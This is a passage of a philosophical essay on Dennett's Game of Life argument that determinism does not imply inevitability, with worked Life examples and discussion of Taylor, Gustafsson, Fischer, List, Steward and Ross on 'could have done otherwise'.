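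Moving one cell across or down crosses one line, so a journey of *a* cells across and *b* cells down through empty space takes at least 2(*a* + *b*) ticks. Johnston points out that the limit also applies to travelling patterns that are not spaceships, such as those that leave debris behind, if they start out finite.

The table compares this limit with the speeds of four spaceships. The speeds of Sir Robin, which moves like a chess knight, and the waterbear come from the Life Lexicon.

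| Spaceship | Cells moved (across + down or up) | Ticks taken | Ticks per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 1 + 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Lightweight spaceship | 2 + 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sir Robin | 2 + 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Waterbear | 23 + 5 | 79 | about 2.8 |

The first three travel at the speed limit. Suppose a glider is heading for a pattern *d* cells across and *d* cells down from it. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so it arrives in 4*d* ticks. A lightweight spaceship sent as a messenger covers two cells in four ticks, but it can travel only along a row or a column. It would need 2*d* ticks to go across and, after something had turned it, another 2*d* to go down, which also makes 4*d*. With *d* = 100, the glider and the messenger both take 400 ticks, even if the turn takes no time.

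The messenger also can't start until the glider has affected something next to the glider's path. Any delay in detecting the glider, or in sending or turning the message, makes the warning late. No better messenger is possible, because the proof covers everything that crosses empty space.

In Dennett's baseball example, the woman escapes because photons bounce off the ball and reach her eyes well before the ball does. Empty space in Life has no counterpart to light. The fastest signals there travel at the same speed as the most common threats, so a pattern cannot see a glider coming the way we see a ball.

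A pattern could still get a warning if the threat were slow or regular. A waterbear takes 790 ticks to move 230 cells across and 50 up, while a signal could in principle make the same journey in 560, leaving up to 230 ticks to prepare. Some patterns, called guns, fire gliders at fixed intervals. A pattern that had a memory and survived the first few gliders could use their timing to predict the next, without needing a signal that outran it.

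The remaining way is to build a track in advance, because the speed limit applies only to empty space and signals can travel faster along existing patterns. The Life Lexicon describes speed boosters, the original of which puts a glider five cells ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a gain of 20 ticks. The fastest tracks reach one cell per tick, the greatest speed possible in Life, since a cell can affect only its neighbours at each step. According to the Life Lexicon's *Lightspeed wire*, Jason Summers discovered a reaction in October 2002 that runs along a chain of beehives at this speed and leaves the chain intact. In 2003 he completed a signalling device based on it, with a period of 1,440 ticks. The mechanisms for using such wires are very large and unwieldy.

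Suppose a lightweight spaceship is 5,000 cells away and heading straight down a row toward a pattern. It will arrive in 10,000 ticks. A signal along a wire beside the row would arrive in 5,000, leaving the pattern 5,000 ticks to respond, minus the time needed to get the signal onto and off the wire. A pattern with such wires would sense danger more like a spider feeling its web than like an eye. The wires would also have to survive, and stray gliders could easily hit a wire 5,000 cells long.

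### Which avoiders exist, and which did Dennett infer?

People have built patterns that survive particular hits, patterns that also deflect whatever hits them, and patterns whose response depends on earlier events. They have also built some of what a pattern would need to detect a threat and act on it. The Life Lexicon describes two eaters that emit a spark, a few briefly ON cells, nine and ten ticks respectively after a glider hits them. The spark appears far enough away to affect something else "around the corner", so one part of a larger pattern can respond to a hit on another part. Of these devices, the two eaters are the closest to a sensor, but builders have used them to make glider guns, not for defence.

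It is also possible in principle to detect a glider without destroying it. Beer's classes include 8,320 surroundings that leave a wedge exactly on its course, all but one of which contain live cells. A sensor would have to touch the glider in one of these ways, or in one of the 15,456 corresponding ways for the rocket, and change in response.

The remaining kind of avoider detects an approaching threat and works out a response in time. Dennett inferred that such avoiders are possible from Life's capacity to contain a universal computer. However, a universal computer can work out anything any other computer can only if it has enough time and space, and a pattern that is about to be hit may not have enough time. A computer in Life sends its signals as gliders, which are subject to the same speed limit as the threat. It would also need protection while it worked, because a stray glider could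 ruin the calculation.

The warning-time figures help to close the timing part of the gap. Suppose that detecting a lightweight spaceship, choosing a response and carrying it out take *N* ticks altogether. The spaceship takes two ticks per cell and a signal on a lightspeed wire takes one, so each cell of wire adds one tick of warning. A wire longer than *N* cells therefore gives enough warning. A slow computer would need a very long wire, so the speed limit makes a sensing avoider enormous but does not rule one out. For a glider coming in diagonally, the wire would have to turn a corner or run diagonally, which is a further engineering problem.

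Protection is harder to guarantee. A hacker can surround a pattern with eaters, but each kind of eater fails against some gliders, and a barrage could arrive faster than the eaters recover. Probably no pattern is safe from everything, but no animal is either, and a pattern only needs to be able to escape some harms to count as an avoider.

How much Dennett needs to show depends on how strictly we read "avoid". If a pattern avoids a harm whenever its own structure lets it survive something that would have destroyed another pattern, the fishhook eater is an avoider, as anyone can confirm by counting neighbours for four ticks. If avoiding also requires detecting the harm before it arrives, the premise rests on the argument from computation. That argument is enough for Dennett, because his premise is only that some deterministic world contains avoiders, and Life's rule allows worlds of any size.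 To reject the premise on these grounds, a critic would have to find a step in sensing, signalling, calculating or responding that the rule excludes, which is difficult given the devices people have already built in Life.

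## What does "could have gone otherwise" mean if only one future is possible?

An incompatibilist can insist that the woman really avoided the baseball only if it might have hit her, so the dispute depends on what "might have" and "could have" mean. Dennett and Christopher Taylor addressed this question in a 2002 handbook chapter, "Who's Afraid of Determinism?", and Dennett returned to it in the third chapter of *Freedom Evolves*.

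In *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, a revised version of the chapter, Taylor and Dennett (2010) traced incompatibilism to two beliefs they considered confused. The first is that nobody in a deterministic universe can truthfully say "I could have done otherwise". The second is that nobody in such a universe really causes anything, because conditions at its beginning settled every event. They answered the first with an account of the word "could".

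### Which worlds count?

Taylor and Dennett began with a toy universe taken from the philosopher W. V. Quine. It contains only matter and empty space, so a complete description has to state whether there is matter at each point of space at each moment. Such a description is a function *f* that gives 1 or 0 for every combination (*x*, *y*, *z*, *t*), and any function of this kind is a possible world. Modern physics would need far more complicated functions, but they thought that the basic project of describing the world with functions had survived.

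Life fits the scheme exactly, because a complete history of a grid gives 1 (ON) or 0 (OFF) for every cell at every tick. Taylor and Dennett used S for the set of all possible worlds and M for the worlds that break no physical law. In Life, S includes every possible sequence of grids, even one in which a glider becomes a block in violation of the rule. M includes only the sequences in which each grid follows from the one before by the rule.

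Something is possible relative to a set of worlds if it happens in at least one of them, and necessary if it happens in all of them. "Socrates might have had red hair" means that some world in the chosen set contains a red-haired man who is enough like the real Socrates for us to call him Socrates. Logic alone does not determine which set to choose. It could be S, M, or a much smaller set that Taylor and Dennett called X.

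The narrow method includes in X only worlds that have the same laws as ours and match it exactly at the moment in question. If determinism is true, all such worlds have the same future, so whatever happened is the only thing that could have happened. The broad method also includes worlds that differ slightly from ours at that moment. Some of those may turn out differently, even though each is deterministic.

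### Austin's putt

The usual test case is a footnote by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who imagined missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He meant that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if conditions had been different. He added that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have done it that time.

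Taylor and Dennett think the footnote can mislead readers because, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) explains, further experiments never take place in precisely the same conditions. A golfer who misses a putt and wants to check whether he could have holed it puts the ball down in about the same spot and tries again. The grass has sprung back a little and his grip is slightly different. If he holes nine putts out of ten, he decides that he could have holed the one he missed. This is the broad method, with his later attempts standing in for the nearby worlds in X.

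If putting involves real chance, so that the ball might go either way with every blade of grass in place, then ten more putts under similar conditions would tell Austin something about the chance he had under the exact conditions of the first. But he would get the same results if putting were fully determined and small differences between attempts decided which ones dropped. The putts cannot distinguish the two cases, so they support the narrow claim only for someone who already believes that putting involves chance.

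The broad method still needs limits. Suppose Austin is a hopeless golfer. If X includes worlds in which years of lessons have made him a champion, then he "could have" holed the putt, which is not what anyone meant. Taylor and Dennett therefore restricted X to worlds very like ours, though they saw no good reason to shrink it until every world in it is identical to ours just before the putt. They offered a loose guideline for a related kind of statement, such as "If you had tripped Arthur, he would have fallen". For this statement, X should contain worlds where you trip Arthur and worlds where you don't, and worlds where he falls and worlds where he stays up, all otherwise as much like ours as possible.

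On a more traditional compatibilist analysis, a person could have done something if she would have succeeded had she tried. Christian List (2011) rejects this in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, because someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying anything except what she does. It can still be true that she would succeed if she tried something else, but hardly anyone would say that she is able to do it. The broad method handles her case better, because she never tries anything else in the worlds close to ours, and so by that method she could not have acted differently.

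Dennett used a car to make his point about experiments again, in a reply to the writer Sam Harris that Miessler (2014) quotes. A driver doing 60 miles per hour can truthfully say that the car can do 80, though she would have to press harder on the accelerator. Dennett concluded that nobody can assess an ability by "replaying the tape". This is right about the car, but it doesn't yet answer the incompatibilist, who wants to know whether the driver could have pressed harder at that moment.

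### Chess programs that could have castled

Taylor and Dennett's longest example is a pair of chess programs that play each other many times on one computer. The programs vary their choices using a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates its numbers by a fixed procedure. According to the passages in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, the generator produces the same digits every time the computer reboots. Running the programs again after a reboot would therefore produce the same varied series of games, move for move.

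Suppose one program loses a game because it failed to castle, a move that takes the king to safety. By the narrow method, it could not have castled, since every rerun from the same start reaches the same position and the program again fails to castle. By the broad method, we look at what it does when something small is different, such as the digits the generator supplies just before the move. If it castles in some of those runs, it could have castled. A program with no instructions for castling would not castle in any of them.

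Anyone who repairs or bets on chess programs needs to tell these two apart, but the narrow method gives the same answer for both. A program's games under slightly different conditions show what it is capable of, even though no game could have gone differently if it had started under identical conditions.

Taylor and Dennett concluded that real indeterminism would add no worthwhile possibilities, opportunities or competences. A chess program that took its random digits from a Geiger counter would play no better than one that calculated them. Information Philosopher objects that someone can work out the procedure behind a pseudo-random sequence and predict it, which nobody can do with quantum events, and that makers of secure codes care about the difference. Likewise, a chess opponent who knew the program's instructions and starting digits could foresee its every move. A Geiger counter would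 remove that advantage, but it would not give the program any new moves.

### A block and a stray cell

In Life we can apply both methods without any vagueness about what the worlds contain. Take a block and one extra ON cell, the stray, in line with the block's top row and separated from it by two empty cells:

```
# # . . #
# # . . .
```

No cell borders both the block and the stray, so no OFF cell turns ON. The stray has no ON neighbours, so it goes OFF at tick 1. The block doesn't change.

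The next grids show what happens if the stray starts out touching the block's corner, and if it starts out touching the block's side:

```
touching the corner      touching the side
tick 0     tick 1        tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
# # .      # # .         . . .      . # .      . # .      . # .      . . .
# # .      # . #         # # #      # . #      # . #      . # .      . . .
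. . #      . # .         # # .      # . #      . . .      . . .      . . .
```

In the corner case, the block's nearest cell has four ON neighbours, so it goes OFF. The two empty cells that border both the block and the stray have three each, so they come ON, while the stray has one and goes OFF. The result is a boat, which never changes again. In the side case, two of the block's cells have four ON neighbours and go OFF at tick 1. The remaining pattern loses two cells at tick 2 and is down to a pair at tick 3. Each cell of the pair has one ON neighbour, so the grid is empty at tick 4.

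By the narrow method, the block in the first grid could not have been destroyed. X contains only that grid, and the rule gives it one future. The broad method also admits grids in which the stray starts somewhere else nearby. There are 60 places for it in the eight-by-eight square centred on the block, and following the rule from each of them gives these results:

| Where the stray starts | Number of places | What happens to the block |
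|---|---|---|
| Touching a side | 8 | Vanishes at tick 4 |
| Touching a corner | 4 | Becomes a boat |
| One empty cell away, level with the block | 8 | Becomes a beehive |
| One empty cell away, just above or below that level, or the same turned sideways | 8 | Vanishes at tick 5 |
| Anywhere else in the square | 32 | Unchanged |

If the stray had been one cell nearer and one cell higher, the whole pattern would have vanished by tick 5. So by the broad method, the block could have been destroyed, although it wasn't.

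Yet the block avoided nothing, just as a rock avoids nothing when a baseball misses it. Under the broad method, there are real alternatives of a kind in a deterministic world, but blocks and rocks have them as well as people. So it may be true that a thing survived although it could have been destroyed, even if it has no ability to avoid anything.

The method can still help identify avoiders if we check when the pattern survives across all of X. The block survives only when the stray has no effect; in the other 28 cases, it is gone within five ticks. The fishhook eater survives some glider collisions that would destroy a block in the same position. A creature that could detect threats in advance would survive many more of them, and its movements would vary with the threat.

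There is another difference between the block and the golfer. The 60 grids differ only in where the stray starts, and none of them contains anything the block does differently by itself. In the worlds that make it true that Austin could have holed his putt, some of the difference is in Austin, who perhaps grips the club a little more firmly. Incompatibilists want to know how he could have gripped it more firmly if everything before that moment was the same. (Steward applies both methods to Dennett's conclusion about inevitability.)

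### The consequence argument

Their reason for doubting it is the consequence argument, which holds that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, and that under determinism these fix everything a person does. Peter van Inwagen gave its best-known versions. Taylor and Dennett attacked it in an appendix, which Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, quotes in full. In their version, *P*₀ is a complete description of the universe at some remote time, *L* states the laws, and the event is Austin's miss:

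1. If determinism is true, *P*₀ and *L* together imply the miss in every possible world. So in any world where he does not miss, *P*₀ or *L* is false.
2. If a person has the power to cause one event, and that event implies another in every possible world, then she has the power to cause the other.
3. So if Austin had the power to cause a successful putt, he had the power to make *P*₀ or *L* false, which is absurd.
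4. So he had no such power.

Taylor and Dennett rejected step 2 because of how they defined "power to cause". Austin has the power to cause an event if there is a nearby world where he takes some action and the event occurs, and if in the worlds near that one the event never occurs without the action. Suppose his putt is for a tournament. "Austin wins with this putt" implies "somebody wins" in every possible world. He has the power to cause his own win, since it requires his putt, but not the power to cause somebody to win, because somebody will win whatever he does. They called the mistake in step 2 a failure of elementary logic.

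The definition comes from their view of causes. Under determinism, an earlier state of the universe is sufficient for what follows, but people who look for the cause of an event mostly want to know what was necessary for it. If determinism is true, the exact state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for Kennedy's death in 1963, but it was not necessary, since he could also have been shot in a universe that began slightly differently.

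Gustafsson replied that the argument does not need step 2, and that incompatibilists no longer use a step of that form. He replaced it with a rule about what *would be true* if a person acted. If someone can do something such that *p* would then be true, and *p* implies *q* in every possible world, then someone can do something such that *q* would then be true. In the tournament, this rule says only that Austin can do something such that, if he did it, somebody would win. That is correct, and it does not give him the power to cause somebody to win. Rebuilt on this rule, with a further one of the same kind, the argument runs as follows:

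1. Suppose Austin could have done something such that, had he done it, he would not have missed.
2. If determinism is true, he could then have done something such that, had he done it, *P*₀ or *L* would have been false.
3. Nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the remote past even *might* have been different.
4. So Austin could have done something such that, had he done it, the laws would have been different.
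5. Nobody can do that either, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

This version survives Taylor and Dennett's objection, and a compatibilist now has to deny a premise. Step 2 holds in Life because identical grids have identical successors, so if a later grid had been different, every earlier one would have been different too. Gustafsson supports step 3 by arguing that when we imagine someone acting differently, we normally leave the remote past as it was.

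Gustafsson (2023) reports in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument* that Taylor, in correspondence, defended the denial of step 3, and that he and Dennett wrote an unpublished reply in 2021. They argued that if a person had acted differently, the past would have been different. Gustafsson finds this fairly convincing, at least for the moments just before the act, but he does not think it makes anyone *able* to act so that the past would have been different. The answer again depends on the choice of X. If being able to do something means doing it in some nearby world, then under determinism the nearby world where Austin holes the putt has a slightly different past, and step 3 is false. If being able requires the actual past, step 3 is true. The argument is valid on either reading, so it cannot show which reading is correct.

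In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett had answered the consequence argument in another way, by comparing it to a joke proof that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can never have been any. The proof fails because mammals came into existence gradually, with no first one. Dennett proposed that choices become "up to me" gradually too. My present choice is up to me because recent choices that led to it were, and so on back, until the trail fades out before the distant past.

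Gustafsson objects that the proof about mammals goes back through a long series of small steps, while the consequence argument goes straight from the remote past to the present. The comparison would work better against the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that to be responsible for a choice, one must be responsible for its causes, for the causes of those, and so on without end. Dennett also conceded in the same passage that events in the distant past were not up to him, which is hard to reconcile with his later denial that the past is fixed.

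### Fischer: can you get there from here?

John Martin Fischer is an unusual opponent for Dennett because he agrees with most of the book's conclusions. He thinks that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism and doesn't require the freedom that libertarians want. But he criticizes Dennett for dismissing that freedom as uninteresting.

Fischer accepts that the broad method is sometimes useful. Scientists often ask what is consistent with the laws of nature without fixing the past, partly because they do not know the whole past. But he argues that a person deciding what to do next thinks of her options as paths that lead on from one actual past, under the actual laws. A benefit on some path gives her a reason to act only if she can "get there from here". Someone who arrives at a station at nine cannot count the 8:30 train among her options, even though she would have caught it if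 she had got up earlier.

Fischer later condensed this into a principle, described in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument* (Ackermans, 2017). An agent has the power to do something only if her doing it can be an extension of the actual past, with the laws of nature held fixed. If determinism is true, only one course of action meets this condition. To avoid this conclusion, a compatibilist must say that each option has its own past, or that people have some control over the laws. Fischer finds both ideas hard to believe, though he admits that neither is contradictory.

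The 60 grids illustrate his point, since they already differ at tick 0 and none branches off from another. Histories in Life can merge, as the sixteen that end in an empty grid do, but never split. A pattern in the middle of a run has only one possible continuation, and the broad method's alternatives all come from other runs with different pasts.

### Who has the burden of proof?

In a passage of *Freedom Evolves* that Fischer quotes, Dennett wrote that philosophers had assumed without argument that asking what was possible means asking what could have happened in exactly the same circumstances. He claimed that serious investigators of possibility never work that way, and that anyone who thinks "real" possibility requires a narrow X now has to explain why. In *Natural Freedom* (2005), Dennett replied to Fischer and two other critics that he and Taylor had chosen to sidestep the consequence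 argument instead of disposing of it. He granted that philosophers can define kinds of free will that are incompatible with determinism, but denied that these kinds matter.

Dennett objected that Fischer's principle takes the actual past as given "down to the last electron" and that nothing motivates this. Ackermans does not find the objection convincing. Fischer did offer a motive by describing how people think when they make choices, a description many of them would recognise, and shifting the burden of proof does not answer it.

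Dennett's point about the electrons is stronger. The traveller at the station treats it as fixed that she got up late and that the 8:30 train has left. She has no opinion about where each particle in her brain is, and her reasoning would be the same if one of them had been somewhere else. So the way people ordinarily think about their options supports holding the past fixed in the respects they know or care about. Fischer needs a further reason to hold it fixed in every respect, as his argument requires.

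Ackermans develops the idea by replacing the actual past in Fischer's principle with the past as far as the agent knows it. An action can be in her power only if it happens in some possible world consistent with everything she knows. Under determinism, many worlds usually fit what a person knows, and before she decides she may duck in some and stand still in others. This describes well how a choice seems to the person making it, but it does not show that she is able to do either thing. If a man doesn't know that his room is locked, his knowledge is compatible with a future in which he walks out, even though he can't. Ackermans states his principle as a necessary condition, so this case is not a counterexample, but compatibilists still have to explain what else ability involves.

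Philosophical Disquisitions challenges incompatibilists by supposing that two futures really were open to the woman, with her eyesight, character and reasons the same in both. Those shared facts then can't explain why she ducked instead of standing still, and it is unclear why having two open futures should make the ducking more truly hers. Some libertarians answer that the woman herself decides, by a power that does not reduce to events inside her, but Dennett thought any such power mysterious.

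### List: open to the agent, closed to physics

List seeks a view between these positions. He agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires more than one possible action, and he does not accept a weaker reading of "can". He also suggests that the broad method may look somewhat ad hoc, since we must judge how much a world in X may differ from ours. He proposes instead that possibility *for an agent* differs from physical possibility, and that determinism restricts only physical possibility.

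List starts from the complete physical state of the world at each time, and a history gives that state at every time. A theory of human behaviour uses less detailed descriptions, which List calls agential states. These cover what a person believes, wants and intends, along with her surroundings on an everyday scale. Each physical state determines the agential state, but many physical states can go with the same agential state. An action is possible for an agent at some time if she performs it in a history with the same agential states as the actual one up to that time.

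A toy example needs two physical states, *p* and *q*, which differ in the position of one ion in the woman's brain:

```
                  time 1                           time 2
physics           p                           →    r
                  q                           →    s

psychology        sees the ball, undecided    →    ducks (r) or stands still (s)
```

The physics is deterministic, since *p* always leads to *r* and *q* always leads to *s*. In psychological terms, *p* and *q* are the same state, "sees the ball, undecided", which can lead to either outcome, so ducking and standing still are both possible for her. This meets part of Fischer's demand, because her options branch off from one past at the level at which people describe each other, but the physical pasts are different.

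On this view, a theory of agency determines which worlds belong in X, so nobody has to judge case by case what counts as close enough. List thinks this is the right theory to use because psychology, and even everyday talk of beliefs and desires, predicts what people do better than physics or neuroscience can. He accepts that psychologists could prove him wrong by finding that a person's agential state always fixes what she does next, since there would then be no branching at that level either. He thinks such a discovery would also threaten our practice of explaining behaviour by people's intentions.

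An incompatibilist can object that the second path exists only because the psychological description leaves something out. The woman is in either *p* or *q*, and if she is in *p*, she will duck and cannot reach *s*. We can get the same kind of branching in Life by describing a grid only as "a block with a stray cell inside the eight-by-eight square". That description fits grids with four different outcomes, but nobody would say that the block has four options.

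List has a good reply about the block. No theory of agency applies to it, because attributing beliefs and choices to it doesn't make anything it does easier to explain, so its branching is not a matter of what an agent can do. His reply about the woman has to be that *p* belongs to physics, and that "what can she do?" is not a question for physics. Fischer would probably not accept this, since the "here" she has to start from includes the ion.

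## Does the argument prove that determinism leaves some things avoidable?

Even if the Life world contains avoiders, Dennett still has to show that this means determinism does not imply inevitability. Steward focuses on this step and asks which things Dennett claims are not inevitable.

### Harms that never happened

Steward calls what an avoider avoids a "fate", meaning an outcome stated with a "that" clause, such as "that this loaf collides with this glider". If an eater destroys the glider first, the collision never happens. By Dennett's premise that anything someone avoids is avoidable, the collision was avoidable, so at least one thing in this world is avoidable.

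The argument is valid, since if some *x* is avoidable, then not every *x* is unavoidable. But the only avoidable thing in the example is a collision that did not occur, so *x* has to include events that never happened, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any such events. Even if there are, Steward says, the conclusion is too weak to be worth stating. An incompatibilist who says that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable means everything that happens in it, so she can agree that the collision was not inevitable. Similarly, a historian can think that the First World War was inevitable and accept that diplomats prevented other wars.

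Dennett seems to have reasoned this way, at least in places. While defending the argument, he remarked that it seems odd to offer particular cases of avoidance as proof of "evitability", which suggests that he meant the avoided harms to be the evitable things.

### Adding the missing steps

Steward then tries to give Dennett a better argument. We do not usually say that somebody avoided something unless it could have happened. For example, nobody avoids a baseball that lands on another continent. And if something else could have happened, then what did happen was not inevitable. In this version, the evitable thing is the actual course of events, in which the loaf survives, rather than the collision. The avoided collision is only evidence that events could have gone differently.

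This seems to contradict Dennett's own definition of determinism. If there is exactly one physically possible future at every instant, it is hard to see how the collision, which was not part of that future, could have happened. Steward supposes that Dennett would answer from his third chapter, by using the narrow method for the definition and the broad method for the collision. She marks the difference with a letter, N for narrow and B for broad. Under determinism, nothing could-N have happened except what did, but a great many other things could-B have happened. The expanded argument runs like this:

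- P1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders avoiding harms.
- C1. So in some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid some things.
- P2. Anything that someone avoids is avoidable.
- P3. Anything avoidable could-B have come about.
- C1*. So in some deterministic worlds, some avoided fates could-B have come about.
- P4. Where avoided fates could-B have come about, not everything that happens is inevitable.
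- C2. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
- C3. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

C1* no longer contradicts determinism, but the last three lines of the argument don't specify which sense of "inevitable" they use. To call an outcome inevitable is, roughly, to say that nothing else could have happened, so distinguishing two senses of "could" also distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". If the glider hits the loaf in some slightly different world, the loaf's survival was not inevitable-B, but it was still inevitable-N, because the eater destroys the glider first in any world exactly like the actual one. The premises therefore establish only that determinism does not imply inevitability-B. Determinism does imply inevitability-N, because if only one future is possible, every other future is impossible.

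Conrad felt that this sense must exist, and Dennett wrote as if it were hard to identify. Steward thinks it is easy, because it follows from the definition of determinism that Dennett adopted. She also doubts that the broad conclusion will comfort many people. Someone who fears that determinism threatens her freedom wants to know what she could have done in the situation she was in. Dennett tells her that things could have gone differently if the situation had been a little different, but he does not explain why that should reassure her.

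A further weakness of the expanded argument is that avoiders play hardly any part in it. The block with a stray cell two empty cells away survives, but it would not have survived if the stray had been in a slightly different place, so its survival was not inevitable-B. That is enough to establish C2 in its B sense, even though the block avoided nothing. Avoiders even make P3 doubtful. Suppose a woman is so quick that she ducks in every one of the slightly different worlds. The ball hits her in none of them, so by the broad method it could not have hit her, although she plainly avoided it. Dennett could include worlds in which she is looking the other way, or he could point to a clumsier avoider, since C1* requires only one avoided fate that could-B have come about. Still, the better a creature is at avoiding harm, the worse an example it makes for this version of the argument, and Dennett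 cannot have wanted that.

### What does "inevitable" add to "determined"?

Dennett could reject inevitability-N. If "inevitable" always means "unavoidable by some agent", then nothing is inevitable merely because each grid has only one successor. He supported this reading with the word's origin. Steward replies that "impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", yet nobody concludes that only feats can be impossible. For example, a Garden of Eden in Life cannot arise from any earlier grid, and we can call this impossible without thinking of anyone trying to make it happen. "Inevitable" could have acquired an impersonal use in the same way, and we could then use it to say that events in the Life world were bound to go as they did.

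Dennett challenged Conrad to say what "inevitable" in this sense adds to "determined". If it adds nothing, calling events inevitable gives nobody a new reason to worry. This would help someone who had accepted determinism calmly until she was told that it made everything inevitable, but not someone who was already worried about determinism itself.

Steward (2021), in *What Is Determinism?*, offers grounds for a different answer. Philosophers now usually define determinism as a logical relation between statements, in which a complete statement of the facts at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails every truth about what happens afterwards. Steward thinks this definition is too weak to capture what people fear about determinism. She proposes instead that the facts at one time *necessitate* the later facts. When one billiard ball strikes another, its speed, the point of contact,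 the surface of the table and much else seem to force the second ball to roll off exactly as it does. On this conception, she writes, past states of affairs draw future ones "inevitably in their train", and this inevitability is defined without reference to agents.

Life can show how the two definitions differ. Suppose one screen runs the rule and a second plays a recording of the same run. On both screens, any grid together with the rule entails the next grid. But if someone switched on an extra cell beside a pattern partway through, the change could affect every later grid on the first screen, while the recording would continue as before, because no grid in the recording makes the next one happen. So if "inevitable" means "necessitated", it means more than "determined" does on the logical definition, which answers Dennett's challenge.

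Oddly, however, this answer means that determinism would not imply inevitability even in the impersonal sense on the logical definition, for a reason that has nothing to do with avoiders, but would immediately imply it on Steward's preferred definition. The definition that Dennett borrowed from van Inwagen is closer to Steward's, since it is about what is *physically possible*.

The recording also supports Dennett's belief that an avoider can avoid something only if what happens next depends on what the avoider does now. On the second screen, the eater does not protect the loaf, because the next frame would show the glider breaking up no matter what the eater looked like. The required dependence need not fix a single outcome, but it is the same kind of dependence that seems threatening in determinism.

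### Is "could have" about other worlds at all?

In the second half of her 2006 paper, Steward argues that Dennett was wrong to explain "could have" by a survey of possible worlds. Her first example is a driver who regrets a wrong turning and says, "I could have turned left at that junction." To check this, the driver remembers that no sign prohibited a left turn and nobody was holding a gun to her head. These are facts about the actual world, and she has no need to compare it with other possible worlds.

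Other worlds do seem to matter when "could" comes with an "if". Perhaps Austin could have holed his putt if a duck had not quacked as he played the stroke. Steward argues that if we imagine worlds in which the duck keeps quiet, no pattern of results matches what we mean by this. If Austin holes the putt in nearly all of these worlds, we learn that he very likely *would* have holed it. If he holes it in some and misses in others, we learn that he *might* have, which could be true of someone with no skill at golf.

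To say that Austin *could* have holed the putt, in the usual sense, is to say that he had the skill to do it. He might have had that skill even if he was unlikely to hole the putt in worlds without the quack, since, in Steward's example, the quack might have given him the idea of trying. Asking what Austin *could* have done in each of the imagined worlds does not help, because answering that question would require another set of worlds, and so on without end.

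Her own account is that "could have", in sentences like these, attributes an ability. "Austin could have holed that putt" means that he had, at the time, an ability that made it likely he would hole it when he tried. This was true because he was a good golfer on good form, the putt was short and the wind was light. We may imagine other worlds to find out what an ability would lead to, but when we say that he had it, we are describing the actual world.

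Dennett conceded that Austin could not have holed the putt "given conditions as they precisely were". Steward does not think Dennett needed to concede even that. When someone asks whether a high jumper could have won, given that he had a strained thigh, "given" draws attention to the thigh, but the question is still about what the jumper was able to do. Read this way, the question about Austin is simply whether he could have holed the putt, and the answer is yes. "Given" can also be read like "if", so that the question is what would have happened if everything had been exactly as it was. Steward thinks this makes no sense as a question about an imagined case, because everything *was* exactly as it was. The only question left is whether Austin holed the putt, and everyone knows that he didn't.

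Steward is probably right that people seldom survey worlds when they talk like this. But Taylor and Dennett could say that nearby worlds make such statements true, whatever the speaker has in mind. Steward allows that one might analyse an ability as a likelihood of succeeding if one tried, which would bring nearby worlds back in. She objects that English speakers describe abilities as things people have in the actual world, but grammar is fairly weak evidence about what abilities are.

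She also objects that Dennett puts a hidden "if" in every "could". That may be unfair to him, because the claim that the putt drops in at least one nearby world is about what is possible and has no "if" in it. Knowles complains of a similar confusion in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*. Some compatibilists rely on the fact that what counts as "possible" varies with context, and Knowles says other philosophers often mistake this approach for an analysis of alternatives in terms of "if".

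### Which premise has to go?

As Steward sees it, C1* contradicts determinism if we give up the survey of worlds, because in a world with one possible future, a fate that did not come about could not have come about. Steward thinks Dennett must then drop either P1 or P3, though the choice is largely a matter of terminology. He can say that real avoidance requires the harm to have been possible, in which case patterns in Life avoid nothing and P1 is false. Or he can say that patterns in Life do avoid things, but that "avoidable" does not imply "could have come about", in which case P3 is false.

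She believes that our world differs from Life because things here really could have gone otherwise. In her view, determinism conflicts with so many ordinary statements about what can and could happen that we would need a very good reason to think it might be true. But whether our universe is deterministic is a question about physics, and it is hard to see how ordinary remarks about junctions and putts could count for much in answering it.

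Steward's account of ability also seems to help her opponents. Austin's skill, his good form, the short putt and the light wind could all exist in a deterministic world. If these are what make it true that he could have holed the putt, he could have holed it even if determinism is true. Patterns can have abilities in this sense too. An eater on an otherwise empty grid can eat a glider, although under the rule no glider will ever reach it. To block this conclusion, Steward would have to show that determinism takes away something else that "could have" requires. The most likely candidate is the opportunity to use an ability, but she admits in a note that she has said "lamentably little" about opportunities.

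Dennett therefore loses less by giving up P3 than it first appears. He can call a harm avoidable if some creature is able to prevent it, and leave open whether the harm could have happened in any other sense.

### Asteroids and the design level

The ambiguity appears in Dennett's claim that evitability has been increasing on Earth. The philosopher Craig Ross's 2007 magazine article *Compatibilism* discusses the claim using an asteroid as an example. Before there were people, nothing on Earth could have stopped an asteroid from hitting it. People might now destroy one on its way, so asteroid impacts that were once inevitable have become evitable.

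Ross objects that if strict determinism is true, human evolution and the destruction of the asteroid both follow from the first state of the universe. So if we destroy the asteroid, it was inevitable that we would. He suggests we might be minor characters in a game in which gods throw asteroids at planets, and that one god might seed a planet with humans to protect it from an opponent's throw.

That god is doing what a hacker does when she puts an eater in front of her loaf, and the eater makes a difference to the loaf. Ross is right that the asteroid's destruction would be inevitable-N. But he goes too far in claiming that compatibilists have no meaningful distinction to use between what happens and what might have happened. A planet with rockets would survive some asteroids that would devastate a planet without them. Its inhabitants have good reason to care about that difference, whether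 or not a god planned it.

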